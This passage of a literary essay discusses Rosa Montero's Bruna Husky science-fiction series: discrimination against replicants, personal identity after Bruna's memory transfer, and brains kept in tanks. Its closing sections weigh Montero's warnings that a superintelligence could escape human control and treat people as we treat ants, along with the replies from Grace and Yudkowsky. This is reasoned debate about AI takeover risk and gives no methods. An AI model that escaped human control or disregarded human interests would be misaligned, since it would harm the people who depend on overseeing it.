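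The campaign draws on some facts. Combat replicants did massacre the humans on Enceladus, and technohumans are stronger than the people who fear them. Technohumans also find it hard to refute a false account of the past, since almost none of them lived through any of it. Yiannis, who is old enough to remember events that the archive misrepresents, warns Bruna that fear makes people crave authoritarian rule.

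Bruna is slow to see the danger. She despises Chi's movement for what she regards as its self-pity, and in a passage that De Sena quotes, she tells Chi that believing the whole universe is in league against you is playing the victim. The warning is sound in general, but in this case there is a conspiracy, and Chi notices it before Bruna does.

Hericio, the leader of the Human Supremacist Party, gives this hatred an ideology. He says he even pities the reps, because they are monsters that humans created, "children of our arrogance and greed". This is cleverer than the drunk's talk of rats, because Hericio starts from the same premise as the technohumans' friends, that humans did wrong in making them, but turns it against the victims. If arrogance and greed produced the technohumans, the arrogant and greedy owe them something, yet Hericio's pity doesn't commit him to anything.

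Martín hears an echo of Spain's Law of Historical Memory in the novel's Law of Artificial Memory. Martín dates the Spanish law to 2006, probably because the government introduced the bill that year, but parliament passed it in 2007, as Law 52/2007. The names are similar, but the laws do almost opposite things. The Spanish law was meant to recover a real past that the Franco dictatorship had suppressed, by recognising its victims and helping families to find their dead, while the novel's law protects a past that a memorist made up. The falsified archive, which Martín discusses in the same passage, is a better parallel. In 2011 Spaniards were still arguing about who had the right to tell the story of the war, and very few people who had fought in it were still alive to dispute what others said.

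### Are technohumans a race, a species or a class?

Pardo-Fernández compares the treatment of Bruna with the segregation of black people and Mexicans in the United States, apartheid in South Africa, and the treatment of African and Asian migrants in the European Union today. The American comparison fits the novel's invented history very well, from slave labour to legal equality to the clerk who may suddenly claim to have no rooms. The comparison with migrants is weaker, because technohumans do not come from elsewhere and are citizens from the start. The novel has actual refugees, the Omaás, aliens who have fled religious wars at home. People despise them more than any other aliens because they are stateless and poor. When Bruna finds that she has spent the night with one, she wants to vomit. Pardo-Fernández rightly stresses the paradox that Bruna feels this disgust even though she suffers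 discrimination herself.

The analogy with race fails on physical differences. Racists invent differences or exaggerate trivial ones, but technohumans really are stronger than humans and die sooner, so the case for their equality can't rest on everyone being the same underneath. Race also passes from parents to children, along with stories, customs and property, but technohumans have neither parents nor children. Each of them is, in a phrase from the novel that Martín quotes, an island with a single castaway, which makes it hard for Chi to unite them as a people.

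Sanz reads the hatred as speciesism, giving less weight to a being's interests because of its species. The insults and Bruna's feeling for the bear Melba support this reading. Katarzyna Beilin and Sainath Suryanarayanan, whom Konstantinova quotes, say that people in the novel treat technohumans somewhat as we treat animals today. This reading has an advantage over the racial one because an argument against speciesism doesn't depend on denying the differences between humans and technohumans. Samaritans' question is a clear example of speciesism, since it uses the patient's species as a substitute for knowing her prospects.

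Unlike animals, technohumans won their rights by fighting and negotiating a peace treaty, and they now sit on the committee that plans their numbers. Konstantinova also points out that the cloned bear doesn't understand her predicament, whereas Bruna understands hers perfectly. Morlay said that technohumans are a species, and the supremacists would agree, but this isn't clear, because technohumans are almost identical to humans and can't breed. Animals have gained some protection by 2109. Slaughterhouses must stun and anaesthetise pigs, and anyone who wants to eat meat needs an expensive licence.

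According to Ramón García, Bruna thinks that the greater discrimination is that of the powerful against the wretched, whether human or not. Her best evidence is the price of air. People who can't afford to live in a clean zone have to move to a contaminated one. Some parents slip back illegally for their children's sake. Others call them "moths", because they come for the light and most get burnt, as the tax police are very efficient. Bruna speaks of a "magnificent democratic system that poisons children who have no money". On a smart avenue she sees a small girl hovering above the ground with a toy jet on her back, and reckons that an hour of this costs as much as two years of clean air for an adult.

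Sanz notes that companies used to own the clean air and charge for it, until the Constitutional Court ruled this illegal. The clean zones then brought in a residence tax that the poor couldn't pay, so they still had no access to clean air. The Constitution of 2098 has likewise changed little for technohumans. Leone also sees a geographical division between a protected north and a poisoned south, which are separated by a wall in the second novel.

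The scene with Caín also supports Bruna's view. Before trying Samaritans, Bruna calls the ordinary emergency service, where a man asks for an insurance number. When she can't find one, he says that it is very sad and cuts her off. He never asks about species. With insurance, Caín would have got an ambulance, and whether she was human might not have come up.

Bruna's view explains more of daily life in Madrid than either of the others, but it doesn't explain TTT. A poor human who comes into money can move to a zone with clean air, but a technohuman can't buy a cure that nobody has looked for. Poverty may be one reason nobody has looked, but almost no one with the power to pay for a search will ever get the disease.

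Bruna sees poor humans and technohumans as being on the same side, but many of the poor humans would be disgusted by the idea. Writing about the moths, Montero remarks that fanaticism and speciesism fed on the dispossessed and the desperate.

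## The later novels: copies, new bodies and superintelligence

In the three sequels, the foot soldiers are again desperate people. By the last one, humans have good reason to fear an artificial mind, and Bruna has a different body.

### Three more cases

*El peso del corazón* (2015) seems to be the only sequel available in English, as *Weight of the Heart* (2016), again in Thwaites's translation. Bruna rescues an orphan called Gabi from a contaminated zone and discovers that the girl has radiation sickness, although the Earth gave up nuclear energy long ago. A seemingly simple job turns into a corruption plot that could upset the peace with Labari. Gabi adds more to the idea of an artificial person than the plot does. Bruna, who nearly killed a crowd for the nonexistent Gummy, now looks after a real child to whom neither blood nor an implant ties her.

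In *Los tiempos del odio* (2018), "The Times of Hate", Inspector Lizard disappears. Bruna's search takes her to a remote colony of the New Ancients, a sect that rejects technology, and then to a conspiracy with roots in the sixteenth century, while the Earth drifts towards civil war. Montero told the Spanish news site elDiario.es that the novel deals with how powerful people exploit lonely adolescents who don't know who they are, and use them as weapons (Garcia Higueras, 2025). She recalled the boys of seventeen and eighteen behind the attack on Barcelona's Rambla. A recruiter can turn a human teenager into a killer just by talking, whereas the conspirators in the first novel needed a forged memory to do the same to Bruna.

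*Animales difíciles* ("Difficult Animals") (Montero, 2025) begins with a recruit of this kind. At five in the morning on 22 January 2111, a petty thief creeps up to a warehouse on the edge of Madrid with an invisibility cloak borrowed from his boss, whom he knows as Máster. He slips past the guard, a combat technohuman, and thinks of her kind as monsters who take jobs from humans. Inside, hundreds of brains float in tanks of glowing yellow liquid, "like the yolk in the white of an egg". They are kéfalos, or "flops", human brains connected to quantum computers by hair-thin wires. The thief sets up a holographic banner that reads "All or none" and places a device on the control console. The tanks burst open, and he hears the brains scream at a pitch almost too high for human ears. Then his body stiffens, and he dies within a minute and a half.

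Eternal, the company that keeps the brains, either hires Bruna or at least benefits from her being hired. The slogan belongs to the *todistas*, an underground movement against the privileges of money, and Eva Cosculluela writes in *La furia de vivir*, her review for the magazine Turia, that they carried out the attack. But the thief thinks the slogan is idiotic and wants to own things that nobody else has. The reader therefore has reason from the first chapter to suspect that somebody is framing the movement, much as the conspirators in the first novel framed the technohumans.

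Bruna's inquiries lead to a journalist who has been following one of the attackers, and then the people involved start to disappear. According to Heraldo de Aragón's *El mundo de mañana* (2025), she and Lizard also come up against Minerva, the artificial intelligence company that dominates the world. The United States of the Earth has deteriorated. A populist called Dong has taken power in a disguised coup and wants to restore the old national borders.

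The reviews were warm, but there is less independent praise than it seems. Cosculluela also wrote the review in *Heraldo de Aragón*, and the two reviews share several phrases. The jacket quotes reviewers on the series as a whole, and one quote comes from Satorras's 2011 review of the first novel. Sònia Hernández of *La Vanguardia*, also quoted on the jacket, prefers Bruna when she faces her troubles alone, and Cuadra, who disliked the rescues, would probably agree.

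### Melba's successors and Bruna's new body

The polar bear Melba offers one model of surviving death. Whenever she dies, bioengineers replace her with another clone so that visitors always have a Melba to see. This doesn't help the bear that died, because her successor has the same genes but won't remember the tank or the tall woman who pressed her palms against the glass.

Bruna has reason to notice this, because her combat body is a mass-produced model. If having the same body were enough for survival, she could face her tumour calmly, since many others with that body would remain. She counts her days because she knows that she would not live on in a stranger with her face.

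Pratt had suggested the opposite arrangement, in which a technohuman's memories move to a new body. This happens to Bruna in the fourth novel. When a powerful poison brings her close to death, Yiannis devises an experimental treatment that transfers her memories to another body, along with what both of Cosculluela's reviews call her "rational, emotional and sensory" information.

The new body belongs to a calculation model, the same type as Merlín. Bruna finds it disappointing, light and tiny, and feels she has gone from a panther to a squirrel. She terribly misses being able to anticipate an attack and strike back within half a second. In exchange, she has a photographic memory and prodigious intelligence.

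Her ten years have also started again. In her old body, she would have had about two years and four months left when the thief enters the warehouse, going by the count on the first page of *Lágrimas en la lluvia*. *Heraldo de Aragón* puts her time in that body at almost seven years, so she must have changed bodies by the spring of 2110 and should have about nine years left. If Yiannis can repeat the treatment, she need never die of the tumour, although it would still kill her bodies.

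This body would ordinarily have received somebody else's 500 scenes. The moral question is whether it had already been activated, because if so, the treatment killed its owner to make room for Bruna.

### Is she still Bruna?

Cosculluela writes that Bruna asks herself again and again who she is, whether she is real, and how many Brunas live inside her. The series contains four cases that help with the question, and each keeps something different:

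| Case | Body | Brain | Memories | Is the original still alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new Melba | A copy | A copy | None | No |
| Nopal's childhood in Bruna | Different | Different | Several hundred scenes | Yes |
| Bruna in 2111 | Different | Different | Apparently all | No |
| A kéfalo | None | The same | Presumably all | Only as a brain |

If a chain of memories makes a person, as Locke's defenders hold, the small woman of 2111 is Bruna. She remembers Merlín's death and her first night with Lizard. Unlike her childhood memories, these come from a life Bruna actually lived. Anyone who thinks a person is a particular living body or brain has to conclude that Bruna died of the poison, and that a calculation android then woke up mistakenly believing she had survived. The brain view does imply that the kéfalos in their tanks have survived.

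In the 1950s, the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out a problem for the memory view. If Yiannis can put Bruna's memories into one body, he could put them into two. Both women would remember being Bruna, and neither would have a better claim to be her. They can't both be her, since they would be two different people. But if neither would be Bruna, it is strange to say that a single copy is, because the only difference is that Yiannis made one copy instead of two.

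Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepted that identity breaks down in such cases but argued that this matters less than people think. In his view, what we care about in survival is that somebody in the future has our memories, intentions and character, with the right sort of connection to us now. Two copies of Bruna would each meet this condition. His argument works well for some of what she wants, such as for somebody to remember Merlín, but less well for her fear of death. She counts her days every morning, and probably wants to go on living herself rather than be succeeded by someone with her memories.

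Even on Parfit's view, Bruna may have lost something through the treatment, because she has changed her brain as well as her muscles. She now forgets nothing, so she will grieve differently than she did when the smell of fried seaweed brought back a dead man's face and she had to hold it off. Some of her old rudeness must also have come from knowing that she could win any fight. If survival is a matter of degree, most of Bruna has survived the treatment, though far less of Nopal has survived in her.

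Cosculluela reads the change of body as a metaphor for growing old, when people gain wisdom and lose strength and speed. This explains Bruna's dismay. It also suggests an answer to her question, since nobody thinks a woman of seventy is a different person from the athlete she used to be. But an old woman has changed slowly, in one body, and has fewer years left than before, while Bruna has gained about seven.

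According to Martín Rodrigo in *Interview with Rosa Montero*, Bruna herself began as Montero's avatar in the virtual world Second Life, and Montero started to imagine the stories in 2007.

### The brains in the tanks

The law lets people become kéfalos only if they are terminally ill or in a similar condition, and only the rich can afford the treatment and its monthly upkeep. Máster wants anybody to be able to become one at any time. The thief can't see the attraction of an eternity in a glass pot with no body, sight or smell. The reader knows little more than he does about what the brains experience, but their scream suggests that they are still people and that he has just taken part in hundreds of murders.

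Bruna's old idea that she is her actions and her days doesn't fit the kéfalos well. A kéfalo can have any number of days, but it can act only as far as the quantum computer allows. Bruna has lost her strength, but she can still go out and interact with people. Most readers would choose her kind of survival if both worked, but the kéfalo's has one advantage, since nobody has to wonder whether a copy has replaced the original brain.

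The *todistas* have a real grievance, because the rich can buy an indefinite future while hardly anyone looks for a cure for TTT. But "All or none" is a poor guide to action, since wrecking the tanks takes life from the people in them without giving it to anyone else. The slogan makes more sense as a demand on a government that could share out a treatment or pay for research, and has chosen not to.

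### An artificial mind of another kind

The jacket of *Animales difíciles* presents the book as a warning about superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human. According to the jacket, humanity is developing one without thinking and may be unable to control it, and it could become "a definitive and brutal weapon". In Martín Rodrigo's interview, Montero calls the novel the most "twilight, political and dark" of the series.

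Such a mind has little in common with a technohuman except that humans made both. Even Bruna's improved brain is recognisably human. Humans could also negotiate with technohumans. When Gabriel Morlay proposed a truce, his enemies understood what he wanted because they also wanted freedom and more life. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would want anything a treaty could offer.

Montero spends much of the series attacking people who fear artificial beings and then asks her readers to fear one, but the two positions are compatible. Hericio's supremacists hate technohumans for what they are, whereas Montero worries about power that nobody can check, a worry that would apply equally to a natural mind with the same abilities. The supremacists also talk about power, and the massacre on Enceladus gives them some grounds. But technohumans are a small minority that can't reproduce, so humans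 can check their power.

Marta Marne's review of *Animales difíciles* in El Periódico quotes the novel's two epigraphs. One is the opening of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, about the best and the worst of times. The other is a line attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "Creating something smarter than you is a basic evolutionary error." This is too simple as biology, since parents often have children cleverer than themselves, and that is not an evolutionary error. The danger comes from making a cleverer competitor that has no stake in its makers' survival. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the point better with the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves.

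The novel is dark, but its jacket calls the ending luminous. Montero told Garcia Higueras that she felt completely at peace when she finished it. She says the ending means that the world will end, "but not today", and that life is beautiful and we should enjoy it. Bruna wakes to almost exactly this thought in the first sentence of *Lágrimas en la lluvia*. Montero has extended one android's predicament to all of humanity. Her answer is more convincing for Bruna, who can't do anything about her tumour, than for a society that could still decide what to build.

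### Montero's own warning

Montero makes the same case outside fiction. In her interview with Garcia Higueras in January 2025, she granted that AI does a lot of good, in medicine for example, and then named three dangers. She regards the loss of jobs as the least of them, since new jobs will appear, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Manipulation of people's minds and of their sense of reality is much worse. The gravest is superintelligence, and here her argument has roughly these steps:

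1. Companies are racing to build it because the winner will own the world, and scientists are so excited by the work that they forget its consequences.
2. The result will not be human, and nobody understands how it works, so nobody will be able to control it.
3. It need not be wicked, like Fu Manchu in the films. It will regard us as we regard ants, which don't know what a human being is and can't make us respect an anthill.

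The second step needs more support than Montero gives it. Doctors used anaesthetics safely for generations without understanding how they worked, but they learned by trial and error, and some patients died. Trial and error won't work with a machine if nobody can recover from the first serious error, so the step holds if superintelligence is as powerful as she supposes.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objected to the comparison with ants in *We don't trade with ants* (2023). She argued that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing other insects off crops, and that we would gladly give them food in return. We don't because we can't talk to them. A superintelligence could talk to us, so it might find it worthwhile to trade with us even if we were far less capable.

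Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, answered arguments of this type in 2024. He argued that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but nothing guarantees that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but people sent many of them to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth their feed. Grace's objection weakens the analogy, since we are better placed than ants to bargain. But our ability to bargain protects us only as long as our work is worth more to the machine than the land and energy we use, and Montero's conclusion doesn't depend on our being exactly like ants.

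Montero also worries about who would own a superintelligence. She told Garcia Higueras that the first superior intelligence would be the only one left, would belong to somebody, and would have its owner's prejudices. She asked her interviewer to imagine Elon Musk in charge of it. But if Musk could direct it, somebody could control it after all. Her two fears are about different outcomes of the same race, and a rule that put the machine firmly under its owner's control would address her fear about the ants but not her fear about the owner.

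In the Portuguese translation of the interview, Montero expects superintelligence "50 years from now". The Spanish phrase was probably *de aquí a 50 años*, which can also mean "within 50 years", so she may have expected it sooner than the translation suggests. In July 2025 she told an audience at the Semana Negra festival in Gijón that AI could wipe out humanity, according to the newspaper Ara. In September 2026 she told the Uruguayan newspaper Primera Hora that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just announced that superintelligence was on its way, and that if he succeeded it could finish us off at any moment. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer she had cited in 2025, said in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected, according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures.

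She also complained to Primera Hora that five technology companies were taking over communications, defence, health, education and transport from Western governments. This is close to the world of Minerva, and it worries her more than AI's effect on writers, though she expects AI to ruin their trade too. In an Infobae interview that Diario de Cultura republished on 24 November 2026, she grouped AI with the atomic bomb and global warming. She said that *Homo sapiens* has existed for 300,000 years and has put itself at risk of extinction three times in the last eighty.

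By then Montero was promoting a new novel, *Un día en la vida de Clarita*, whose heroine is a 65-year-old bank clerk on her last day before retirement. She has said she may bring Bruna back in a book of stories if she misses her too much.
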